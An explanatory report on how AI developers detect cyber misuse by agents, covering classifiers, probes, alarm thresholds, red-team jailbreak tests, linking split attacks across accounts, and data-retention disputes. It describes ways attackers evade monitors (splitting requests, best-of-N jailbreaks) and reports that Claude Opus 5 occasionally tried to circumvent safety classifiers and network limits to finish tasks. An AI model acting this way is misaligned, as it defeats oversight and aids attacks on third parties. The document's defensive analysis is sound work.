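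On the other side, Ballmer argues that agents are a new class of attacker and that thresholds based on human or script behaviour will systematically miss them. His employer sells a platform for writing new detection rules, so it also has an interest in the answer. His argument is only partly right. Suppose a person issues one command every 20 seconds, an agent one every three seconds and a script 50 a second. An alarm set at ten commands a second would miss the agent, as he says. An alarm set at one command every ten seconds would catch it, but would also flag every administrator's script and every approved agent. The main difficulty is therefore that a threshold low enough to catch agents produces too many false alarms.

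Mittelsteadt and colleagues have a stronger argument for new methods. Detectors often learn from repetition, so an agent that keeps changing its code and route gives them less to learn from. The researchers think existing methods will probably catch far fewer attacks by agents than conventional ones, but this is a forecast rather than a measured result.

The two sides are partly talking about different rules. An alarm for copying a server's password store works equally well against a person and an agent, but a rule that depends on a certain speed or a fixed order of steps may not. Anthropic is keeping the first kind of rule and has expanded its classifiers and probes to cover the techniques that high-risk attackers favour. It is also developing signals for agents that carry out many steps and change course by themselves.

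The experts preferred anomaly detection. But other people Bollinger and colleagues interviewed said its record in cybersecurity was mixed, and that signatures written by people had historically worked better.

Better data could settle much of this dispute, but security teams do not usually record whether an attack involved AI. The practitioner explained that the distinction does not affect their immediate job of stopping a breach. His impression that AI-run and human attacks look alike is therefore hard to check, since he may have dealt with some AI-run attacks without recognising them. Bollinger and colleagues, who call their list of signs untested, propose letting autonomous agents attack controlled networks to see which signs appear. The experiment would also need human teams attacking the same networks, and administrators and approved agents working in the background, to measure how often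 each sign raises a false alarm.

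## How does a classifier for cyber misuse work, and how often is it wrong?

Speed, breadth and odd mistakes also turn up in harmless work, so developers rely heavily on classifiers, which check the content that passes through a model for misuse. Building a classifier starts with someone writing down what counts as misuse.

### From a written policy to a score

A cyber policy sorts requests into prohibited, dual-use and harmless ones. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, lists extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data among the uses the company forbids even for vetted security professionals. Writing secure code and fixing known flaws are harmless. Dual-use tasks such as writing an exploit are hard to judge because an attacker needs an exploit to break in, and a defender may need one to prove that a flaw is real.

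According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company blocks the public from cyber work that is more useful to attackers than to defenders. The two are the same model, but Fable is for the general public and has stricter safeguards, while Mythos is for vetted users. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, because defenders usually have the source code of their own programs, but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies distribute software, because attackers often have only those. Anthropic accepts that this stops some people with innocent reasons. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, points out that the same rule in an earlier model favours companies that publish only their binaries, presumably because outsiders can't use the model to examine their products.

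The developer then collects examples of both misuse and legitimate use. Anthropic started with exchanges that broke its policy and altered them to resemble the disguises it worries about most. It then repeatedly added attacks generated by its own automated attackers, and gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because these make widespread abuse possible. Training also needs harmless examples that look suspicious, such as a student's question about how ransomware spreads. Without them, a classifier may learn to flag security vocabulary instead of misuse.

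A text classifier takes in the prompt, the output and any tool calls and produces a score or label. It is often a language model itself. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models prompted or specially trained for the job, several of which can run at once.

A probe works from the model's activations instead. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes long lists of numbers. To build a simple probe, engineers run harmful and harmless examples through the model, save one of these lists, *h*, for each example, and find a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* that separate the two groups as well as possible. The score for a new piece of activity is

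*s* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w*·*h* + *b*)</sup>),

where *w*·*h* means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The score lies between 0 and 1. Because the model has to compute *h* anyway, a probe costs almost nothing to run, whereas a second language model has to process the whole text again. But a probe only fits the model that its makers trained it on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its probes, which it calls activation classifiers, separately for each one.

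A score leads to action only when it passes a threshold. Suppose that the score is a reliable probability *p*, so that about one in a hundred sessions scoring 0.01 really is malicious. Let *C*<sub>m</sub> be the cost of missing an attack and *C*<sub>f</sub> the cost of wrongly flagging a harmless session. Flagging is worthwhile when *pC*<sub>m</sub> is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>f</sub>, which is the same as

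*p* > *C*<sub>f</sub> / (*C*<sub>f</sub> + *C*<sub>m</sub>).

If missing an attack is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the threshold is a 1 per cent probability of an attack. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the developer does next. Logging the activity does little harm, using an analyst's time to review it is worse, and stopping an honest customer halfway through a job may be worse still. A developer can therefore set several thresholds on one score, logging activity at a low one and blocking it only at a high one.

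### Why an agent is harder to score than a chat

A question typed into a chat often reveals its purpose. If someone asks for a program that will encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom, the request itself contains most of the evidence a classifier needs. An agent attacking the furniture retailer would at some point request a command that opens a configuration file, but a programmer's agent makes the same request many times a day. Opening the file is theft only if the agent has no right to be on that server, and the evidence for that may be hundreds of steps back in the context or missing from it.

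Much of an agent's context also comes from tools rather than a person. An agent doing legitimate updates to the retailer's web shop may read security notices full of descriptions of attacks, while an agent carrying out an attack may spend an hour on ordinary customer records. A classifier that reacts mainly to vocabulary will wrongly flag the first agent and miss the second.

The persistence that may have exposed GTG-1002 also makes false alarms more likely for honest people who run long jobs. If a classifier scores each step separately and has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless one, a harmless session of 200 steps has an 18 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm.

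Averaging the scores avoids this problem but hides short attacks. If four of the 200 steps score 0.9 and the others score 0.05, the average is only 0.067. A language model could judge the whole session at once, but that is expensive for a developer like Anthropic, whose classifiers have to process trillions of tokens.

The classifier also has less time with an agent than with a chat, because a harness can run a tool call as soon as it arrives, while a chat answer does no damage until somebody acts on it. OpenAI has a separate monitor for agents that overstep their users' instructions. It runs while the agent works, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. When requests reach OpenAI without a lasting conversation identifier, the monitor can examine each one but can't connect them into a complete sequence or automatically pause the conversation.

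### Two stages and a worked example

To keep costs down, developers run a cheap screen over all traffic and pass only the suspicious cases to a slower, stronger model. Suppose that 50 of a million sessions are malicious. The first stage catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. The second stage then keeps 90 per cent of the true alarms and only 1 per cent of the false ones. (All of these numbers are invented.)

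| | Malicious sessions | Harmless sessions | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 50 | 999,950 | – |
| Flagged by the first stage | about 48 | about 1,000 | 4.5% |
| Still flagged after the second | about 43 | about 10 | 81% |

Attacks are so rare that more than 95 per cent of the first stage's alarms are wrong, despite its apparently high accuracy. The second stage makes the alarms usable and has to read only about 1,050 sessions. Even if it costs 100 times as much per session as the first stage, it adds only about a tenth to the total cost of screening.

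The drawback is that either stage can now miss an attack. Together the stages catch 85.5 per cent of the attacks, and the other seven raise no final alarm.

The 81 per cent figure also depends heavily on how many of the first stage's false alarms the second stage rejects. These are the hardest harmless sessions to classify, since the first stage has already got them wrong. If the second stage flagged 10 per cent of them instead of 1 per cent, only 30 per cent of the final alarms would be right. That could happen if the developer trained both stages on similar examples, so that they made similar mistakes. OpenAI tries to avoid shared mistakes in its safeguards against biological weapons by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers.

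Anthropic checks Fable 5.1's traffic for cyber misuse in two stages. A probe screens all traffic and escalates anything it flags as related to cyber. A trained language model then examines the escalated traffic, and the decision to block the conversation depends on the results of both stages. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes the same design for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model.

OpenAI's system for GPT-6 Astra is similar. Fast classifiers check whether a message concerns cybersecurity or biology. If any of them flags it, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, matches the response to a category in a list of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk. For riskier uses, OpenAI also runs a probe on Astra's activations while it writes its answer. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output until a separate check either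 blocks it or lets it continue.

In both systems, the first stage mainly detects whether a session is about security. Honest security staff work on that topic all day, so the second stage has to distinguish attackers from defenders almost entirely on its own. Suppose that 2 per cent of harmless sessions concern security and the first stage passes on all of them, along with all 50 attacks. A second stage with the same rates as before would then produce 45 true alarms and about 200 false ones, so only 18 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

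### Blocking, logging or handing over

Blocking is the only response that can stop an attack at the step where the classifier detects it, but it also means that every false alarm interrupts a legitimate user. In the worked example, a developer that blocked on the first stage alone would stop about 1,000 legitimate sessions to catch 48 attacks. Attackers can also infer from a block that something in their request triggered it, and try again with different wording.

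An agent working for an honest user may also try to get round a block. During internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model occasionally tried to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish a user's task. These attempts and rarer ones to gain illegitimate access to a service together occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions.

Logging does not interrupt anyone or warn the attacker. Investigators can study the activity, find linked accounts and identify victims, but the attack continues in the meantime. Logging also requires the developer to store prompts and outputs, which it does not do for customers with a zero data retention arrangement. A real-time classifier can still block these customers' requests, but investigators have few records to examine afterwards.

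Developers sometimes both monitor a model and limit who can use it. Anthropic used probes to monitor Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to vetted partners, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in the model's system card.

Developers can also respond more mildly than by blocking a request. Anthropic can add instructions to the model's prompt when a classifier suspects that somebody is trying to produce malware. OpenAI can make Astra refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from accounts that it considers risky. On most interfaces, Anthropic hands a flagged Fable 5.1 request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so a user whose request was wrongly flagged still gets an answer. The classifiers fired consistently during Anthropic's tests of cyber ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more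 help than Opus 4.8 does.

That still leaves an attacker with a capable model, although Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards. All the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026 used its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos and noted that safeguards greatly reduce those two models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well have helped, but Fable 5 was available for only part of the period, some attackers may have been satisfied with the other models, and Anthropic could report only the misuse it had found.

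### What the published results measure

Anthropic tested the Fable 5.1 classifiers on examples from each category of harmful cyber activity and measured recall, the share of harmful examples they flagged. It says the classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning they flagged essentially every example. This shows that they can recognise the kinds of misuse Anthropic has thought of and collected, but it is weaker evidence that they can catch attackers who disguise their work in new ways.

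For a second test, on searches for software flaws, Anthropic sampled traffic from its monitoring probes and had a language model grade the samples. This makes the test more realistic, but the samples would leave out any attack the probes had missed, so the measured catch rate may be too high. Even so, the classifiers for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, missed some of the forbidden searches in compiled binaries.

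OpenAI tested both tiers of its system together on examples that experts had checked. The examples included borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of rarer behaviour. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult examples, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the false-positive rate on them will probably be much higher than on ordinary traffic. Neither company's test measures how often its classifiers raise false alarms across all the activity they screen, and the worked example shows that this rate is decisive.

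OpenAI also measured how often its models, without any classifiers, refused requests from automated attackers. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the cyber attempts, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. The comparison exaggerates the older model's weakness, since the attackers had designed their prompts to defeat earlier models. But Astra failed to refuse about one attempt in twelve, which is a good reason to have a separate classifier.

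OpenAI has expanded its safeguards quickly. GPT-5.4 was its first general-purpose model with protections for high cyber capability, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*. These extended the protections of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. By July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models.

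This figure is weak evidence of accuracy. If traffic was the same, a tenfold increase means the earlier safeguards blocked at most a tenth of the activity that OpenAI now considers potentially harmful. Either they missed most of the harmful activity, or OpenAI has since widened its definition of it. A wider definition or a lower threshold would also catch more legitimate work, and OpenAI acknowledges that the new measures can create friction for harmless users.

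Both developers also hired outside testers, called red teams, to try to defeat the safeguards. The testers looked for jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to give forbidden help. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests.

| Tester | Model | Extent of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, no universal jailbreak |
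| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan | Fable 5.1 | 24 files with known flaws | No working exploit |
| Gray Swan | Fable 5.1 | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information for two dual-use questions |
| Four private firms | GPT-6 Astra | Extra access, including feedback on what triggered a block | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria |

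These results suggest that a casual attacker would struggle, but they don't rule out a moderate success rate for a skilled one. If an attacker had a 12 per cent chance of success in each of Gray Swan's 24 scenarios, and the attempts were independent, they would fail in all of them about one time in 20. The result for Astra also doesn't show whether the firms found jailbreaks below the severity threshold. Some attempts did partly succeed. In four sessions, outside testers produced a working exploit by combining help from Fable 5.1 with other assistance. OpenAI's own searches found jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and the company says it has since addressed them.

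Anthropic also runs an automated attacker against its own models. The attacker has 400 calls per attempt, learns when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point and retry. Each attempt has a goal that software can check, such as encrypting a simulated victim's files. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. This is a better test of a classifier that has to stop agents than a list of forbidden questions, because a real attacker's agent would also retry.

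### When classifiers block defenders

Classifiers also hinder people who protect systems. Anthropic warns on its help page that its safety classifiers may interrupt the work of malware analysts and staff who check whether a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI reports that, under its standard safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4 per cent of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration that a flaw is real. Under the looser safeguards for verified defenders, it completed 92 per cent. For red-teaming tasks, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 per cent.

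A developer would not count much of this blocking as error. Anthropic defines a false positive as a use that the classifier is not intended to block, and its policy for the public deliberately covers high-risk dual-use work. When Fable 5.1 refuses to write an exploit for an honest tester, the classifier is therefore working as intended, even though the tester's work is harmless. As a result, a developer can report a falling false-positive rate while many defenders notice little improvement.

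The developers defend their caution by arguing that more capable models need a wider margin of safety. Anthropic says it will continue to block some harmless and borderline uses of Fable 5.1 while it improves the classifiers. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic made the classifiers for Opus 5 less restrictive than those for Fable 5. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 finds flaws nearly as well as Mythos 5 but is much worse at turning them into exploits. The looser setting is reasonable because an attacker gains less from each harmful request the classifiers miss.

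OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to reduce the burden on legitimate users. If a classifier blocks a request to GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user can retry it on a less capable model. Vetted defenders also get fewer classifier-based refusals for work such as malware analysis, though OpenAI still blocks credential theft. Anthropic has a similar programme but warns that approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work.

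Anthropic has also made its classifiers more selective. To check this, it took cyber-related traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The result depends on how accurately the language model sorted the sessions. If it mistook a disguised attack for defensive work, the test would count a correct block as a false alarm.

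Anthropic's largest claimed improvement is for Opus 5, whose classifiers it expected to trigger 85 per cent less often than the earlier ones. thezvi also reports that the trigger rate of safety classifiers on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42 to 5 per cent, while those of OpenAI's Sol never triggered. He considers it a great trade for anyone who can accept catching 99 per cent of misuse instead of 100.

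The worked example supports him. If the first stage caught 94 per cent of attacks instead of 95 but raised 85 per cent fewer false alarms, it would miss one more attack in every two million sessions. False alarms would fall from 1,000 to 150 per million sessions, and the share of alarms caused by real attacks would rise from 4.5 to about 24 per cent.

But the 85 per cent reduction covers all alarms, true and false, and Anthropic changed its policy at the same time. Opus 5 is now allowed to search source code for flaws, so its classifiers no longer need to block this common type of request. Some of the reduction therefore comes from permitting more work rather than recognising attacks more accurately. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same traffic and judge both by the same policy.

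## How can a developer see a campaign that no single request reveals?

The classifiers described so far mostly judge one request or one session at a time. An attacker can get past them by splitting an attack into pieces too small to recognise. To find such an attack, a developer has to connect requests that arrived separately, which requires keeping some record of them.

### What splitting hides

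The furniture retailer's attacker might send four requests, each to a fresh instance of the model, asking which software a web server runs, how to test a plug-in for a certain flaw, whether a password opens a database, and how to compress a large table. Programmers and administrators make requests like these every day. A detector that scores each request separately would be right to score all four low, and lowering its threshold would mainly flag administrators. Examining the requests together would provide evidence of the attack, because all four concern the same company and the later ones use results from the earlier ones.

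In the GTG-1002 campaign, according to Anthropic, the harness kept track of each attack, decided when to start the next phase and assembled the results from many sessions. But Claude also wrote progress reports listing the services it had discovered, the credentials it had collected and how far the attack had got. Operators used these reports to resume interrupted work and hand it over to each other. Each report therefore described much of an attack in one document that passed through Anthropic's systems. A detector could look for such documents, although a hired tester's report to a client contains much the same information.

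Some attempts to defeat safeguards are also visible only across requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation has an independent 1 per cent chance of working, at least one of 300 will succeed about 95 per cent of the time. The failed attempts are the best warning, but a system can count them only if it keeps a record of them.

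### Linking requests, sessions and accounts

A developer can look for connections at several levels, and each has innocent explanations:

| Link | What the developer compares | Why honest users may match |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Requests in one conversation | A long security update involves many suspicious-looking steps |
| Account | Sessions under one login or API key | A whole department may share a key |
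| Infrastructure | Network addresses and devices | An office or privacy service puts many people behind one address |
| Payment | Cards and billing details | An employer pays for many accounts |
| Tools | The harness's instructions, tool names and file layouts | Thousands of people may use the same open-source harness |
| Targets | Addresses, domain names and passwords in prompts | Staff and contractors work on the same systems |

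Attackers can easily break some of these links by opening new accounts, using other cards or hiding their network address. Rewriting the harness takes more work. An attacker cannot change the target without giving up that attack, so the target may be the hardest link to break.

Stolen credentials can also help a developer link sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an agent delegated tasks to other agents and retained stolen credentials between sessions. If the same unusual password appears in two apparently unrelated accounts, the accounts are probably connected. A developer could search for such matches by storing a hash of each password (a code computed from the password that is hard to reverse) instead of the password itself.

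However, searching for links among many accounts also turns up coincidences. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of an accidental match for each pair would produce 500 false links. A developer that merged an attacker's account with an honest customer's because of one such match would wrongly suspect the customer. It is safer to require two largely unrelated links, such as the same target and the same unusual harness.

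### The methods developers have described

Reading everything an account has done takes a lot of compute. An account with 2,000 sessions of 50,000 tokens each has produced 100 million tokens. If a model first reduces each session to a 100-token summary, a second pass has to read only 200,000 tokens to judge the whole account. Anthropic said in *Building safeguards for Claude* that it used this method, called hierarchical summarisation, to monitor potentially harmful cyber activity. But a summary such as "tested a database login" leaves out the address that would connect the session to another one. The developer can tell the model to keep such details, but this makes the summaries more sensitive.

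Clustering groups similar activity across many accounts. Anthropic's tool Clio has a model describe each conversation briefly, converts the descriptions into lists of numbers and groups similar ones. Anthropic reported in 2024 that Clio had helped it find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although none of the conversations broke its rules when read alone. Clustering suited this case because the spammers' prompts resembled each other. But if an offensive agent scans one company and sorts data stolen from another, the two tasks may end up in different clusters unless the developer also groups activity by harness or target.

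An account risk score lets a weak warning from last week affect how a developer treats a request today. For example, OpenAI can make GPT-6 Astra refuse more dual-use requests from accounts it considers risky. The score is least useful for new accounts, which have no history, and for stolen accounts, whose history comes from the legitimate owner's use.

Human investigators usually start work after one of these systems has raised an alarm, as they did with GTG-1002. A model can search a large record for repeated targets or tools, and a person judges whether the matches point to the same attacker. This works well for finding how far a known campaign extends, but it is much slower than the attacks.

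The accounts of these methods explain what they are for without giving rates of missed campaigns or wrongly linked accounts.

### How weak evidence adds up

A sequential test is a standard way to combine many weak pieces of evidence as they arrive. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version during the Second World War to inspect goods without testing more of them than necessary. Applied to an account, the test gives each request a likelihood ratio, *L*, which is the probability of seeing that request from an attacker divided by the probability of seeing it from an ordinary user. A ratio above 1 points towards an attack and a ratio below 1 points away from it. After *n* requests,

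odds of an attack = starting odds × *L*<sub>1</sub> × *L*<sub>2</sub> × … × *L*<sub>n</sub>.

The developer raises an alarm when the odds that an account belongs to an attacker pass a chosen level. If, for illustration, those odds start at 1 in 100,000 and each of the account's requests is 1.1 times as likely to be sent by an attacker as by a legitimate user, no single request would justify investigating the account.

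| Requests seen | Odds multiplied by | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.0026% |
| 50 | 117 | 0.12% |
| 100 | about 14,000 | 12% |
| 121 | about 100,000 | 50% |
| 150 | about 1.6 million | 94% |

Attackers spread their work over several accounts so that each one looks harmless. If 15 accounts send ten requests each, the odds for each account rise only 2.6 times. A developer that correctly links the accounts can combine the evidence from all 150 requests, which raises the odds by the full factor of 1.6 million.

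Honest users do not normally drift towards an alarm, because many of their requests have ratios below 1. If the ratios are correct, the chance that an honest account's odds will ever rise by a factor of *A* is at most 1/*A*. Among a million honest accounts, an alarm at a factor of 14,000 would therefore wrongly flag about 73 at most. If the same population included ten attackers and all of them reached the threshold, about one alarm in eight would be genuine.

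All this assumes that the requests are independent, meaning that once the developer knows whether a user is an attacker, one request does not help predict the next. Real requests often are not independent. An agent that scans 100 addresses may send 100 nearly identical requests, which together provide little more evidence than one. If the 150 requests in the example were 15 different requests, each repeated ten times, the odds would rise by a factor of about 4 instead of 1.6 million.

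A programmer who spends a day replacing leaked passwords will send many requests that each look slightly suspicious for the same innocent reason. A test that treats these requests as independent will put the probability that the programmer is an attacker close to 100%. Comparing attackers with an "ordinary user" causes a similar problem for hired security testers. A tester may be just as likely as an attacker to send each request, which gives a ratio of 1, and multiplying by 1 leaves the odds unchanged however many requests there are.

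Small errors in the ratio matter too. If the true ratio is 1.05 instead of 1.1, the probability after 150 requests is about 1.5 per cent, not 94. An attacker who knows roughly how the test works can also add harmless requests, since one with a ratio of 0.91 cancels one with a ratio of 1.1. Developers can reduce these problems by counting repeated requests once and checking the test's results on whole sessions of real traffic. Without that check, they should not take a figure such as 94 per cent literally.

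### Raising the alarm early

Early warning means an alarm before the attacker gains access or steals data. For the retailer, an alarm during the first scan could prevent the break-in. An alarm after the attacker has reached the database server would be too late to prevent it, but may still keep the customer table from being stolen. The developer may see signs of an attack before the target does, because an attacker might use the model to write and test an exploit before sending it.

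The evidence is weakest at the beginning of a campaign. In the example, an alarm after 100 requests has a 12 per cent chance of being right, so about seven of every eight such alarms would concern honest users. After another 50 requests, the chance rises to 94 per cent. Those requests take about 17 seconds at three requests a second, or about 17 minutes at one request every 20 seconds. But an agent might break in during those 50 requests, so even a short wait can be too long.

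The developer can respond in stages. Under the decision rule in the previous section, acting on a 12 per cent probability of an attack is worthwhile if missing an attack would do more than about seven times as much harm as acting wrongly. The rule could justify an urgent review by an analyst, or a temporary limit on scanning tools, well before it justified banning the account.

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it was prototyping early-detection systems for autonomous attacks. It based its June 2026 retention rule, described below, on the claim that its safeguards can find espionage and extortion campaigns only by looking across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September 2026, describes automated monitoring of a rolling window of traffic, in which old records drop out as new ones arrive. The monitoring looks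 for serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities and signs of stolen credentials.

This is more specific than the 2025 announcement, and some of those signs could appear before a break-in. But Anthropic did not present the monitoring as the result of the earlier prototypes, and it gave no figures for how early the alarms come, how many attacks they catch or how often they are wrong. The announcement includes many endorsements from customers, who mostly praise the control they will have over their data. None describes an attack that the system caught, because it had not yet launched. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, reports that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe later evaluated the system in private testing, but this does not show that it gives early warning.

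OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions, such as repeated probing of safeguards or coordination between accounts. It is also meant to detect agents that carry on after their user has told them to stop. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* pointed out that OpenAI had given few details of how the system would handle false positives. Both companies' announcements make a convincing case for looking across requests, but neither demonstrates how well its system performs.

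### The conflict over keeping records

Many businesses that send confidential material to a model had zero data retention agreements. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended that option for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, and began keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. The change mainly affected organisations with these agreements, because Anthropic already retained data from consumer accounts.

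Anthropic said that none of its staff could read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could do so in certain cases, such as after an automatic flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. The 30 days were a minimum, and Anthropic reserved the right to keep material longer for a safety investigation or to meet a legal duty. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years.

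According to Anthropic, customers in regulated industries generally accepted the security argument, but many found the rule difficult in practice. They would have had to tell their own customers that another company held their data, and rewrite contracts. Some also work under laws or rules that restrict who may read legal advice, unpublished financial information or drug safety reports, so letting even a careful reviewer at Anthropic read this material was a problem for them.

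According to the DeepLearning.AI article, many businesses declined to use Fable 5 as a result. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic had acknowledged that customers used to zero retention would dislike the policy and that its business could suffer, especially if competitors did not follow.

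OpenAI did not follow, and when it previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August, it promised to keep offering zero data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presents the two policies as rival approaches. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, and Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) attributes the change to pressure from business customers.

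EFS was not ready, so Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the public beta opened on 23 November. For nearly three months, Anthropic let some organisations use these models without the stored records it had called necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse. The decision is easier to defend because large, known companies may be unlikely attackers, but Anthropic had also warned that criminals steal such companies' credentials and that this is difficult to detect without monitoring their traffic over time.

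A sequential test needs only one running number per account, so a developer could in principle update the odds after each request and discard the text. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a "meaningful period" but did not show that this had to be 30 days. However, the developer cannot tell from a running number that two accounts attacked the same company, and cannot recalculate the number when investigators discover a new method of attack. Both tasks require at least some details of the old requests.

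### Where the data sits and who receives the alert

Under EFS, the customer supplies storage in its own cloud account. Anthropic's systems send prompts and outputs to that storage, then delete their temporary copies. The stored records are encrypted with keys the customer controls. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the records may also include the model's reasoning. Customers who use these models still have to keep the records for 30 days.

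Anthropic's software then scans the records for patterns. When a customer reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed service, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays within the provider's environment. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the software would do "occasional 15-minute scans". This phrase leaves unclear whether a scan lasts 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of activity, and how long the gaps between scans are. The gaps matter because some of the intrusions described earlier took only about three hours.

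If the software finds a potential threat, it creates a Safety Case. This contains the type of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the suspicious transcripts, but no prompts or outputs. The customer's security team can add the Safety Case to the system that collects their other alarms. Anthropic also receives an alert, but no access to the conversations.

Abdullahi writes that the customer's team then reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. But according to Exame, EFS stores the records in a protected format that the team cannot read directly. Both accounts can be true if the team uses the identification numbers to find the conversations in its own logs. In that case, a customer that keeps poor logs may be unable to investigate an alarm.

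Private Safety Processing divides the information in a similar way:

| Arrangement | Where prompts and outputs stay | Who receives an alert | Can the developer's staff read them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic, or in Amazon's or Google's cloud for customers who buy Claude there | Anthropic | Approved reviewers can, for example after a flag |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | The customer; Anthropic gets an alert without the content | No |
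| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer; OpenAI gets the category and severity | Only if the customer shares them |
| OpenAI's Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted on servers that OpenAI manages | The customer; OpenAI gets the category and severity | Only if the customer shares them or the law requires it |

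OpenAI's developer documentation says the company can also impose an arrangement called Safety Retention on specific customers if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI can then store content that its classifiers have flagged, and people can read it. This helps with a customer already under suspicion, but it cannot recover conversations that OpenAI never stored.

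In all these arrangements, software still reads the conversations. The DeepLearning.AI article stresses that "our employees can't see it" is a different promise from "our systems can't see it". It also noted in early September that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia thinks OpenAI's approach is feasible and that verification is the hard part.

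Confidential computing may help with verification. Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses it in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. A program runs in a sealed part of a computer that even the operator should be unable to inspect, and remote attestation gives outsiders cryptographic evidence of which program is running there. A customer could use that evidence to check that the scanner is the one it approved. But developers have to change their detectors as attackers adapt, and somebody has to approve each new version. Tetali lists software updates among the open problems, along with appeals and incidents.

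### What the developer may miss

If the developer's staff cannot read the transcripts, they may be unable to warn the victims. Suppose a criminal steals a bank's API key and uses it to attack a furniture retailer. Anthropic would receive an alert that the bank's account showed signs of a cyberattack, but its staff could not see the retailer's name, which would be in the prompts. Only the bank could pass the name on, and it might hesitate to reveal that its account had been used to attack another company. After GTG-1002, Anthropic's investigators could identify and notify affected organisations because they could read the attackers' conversations.

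Unlike Anthropic, the bank can check whether its own staff or agents sent the requests. Alerting the customer is therefore a sensible way to deal with stolen keys, provided somebody acts on the alert quickly. Help Net Security notes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue.

The arrangement works badly if the customer is the attacker, because the alert then warns the attacker, who can change methods. Approval requirements make this less likely, and Anthropic still gets its own alert and could act on it. A more common problem may be that the attacker is a user of a product that the customer has built on the developer's model. The customer would then have to do much of the investigation that the developer would otherwise do. Some of these customers want EFS so that their users' data and identities stay with them.

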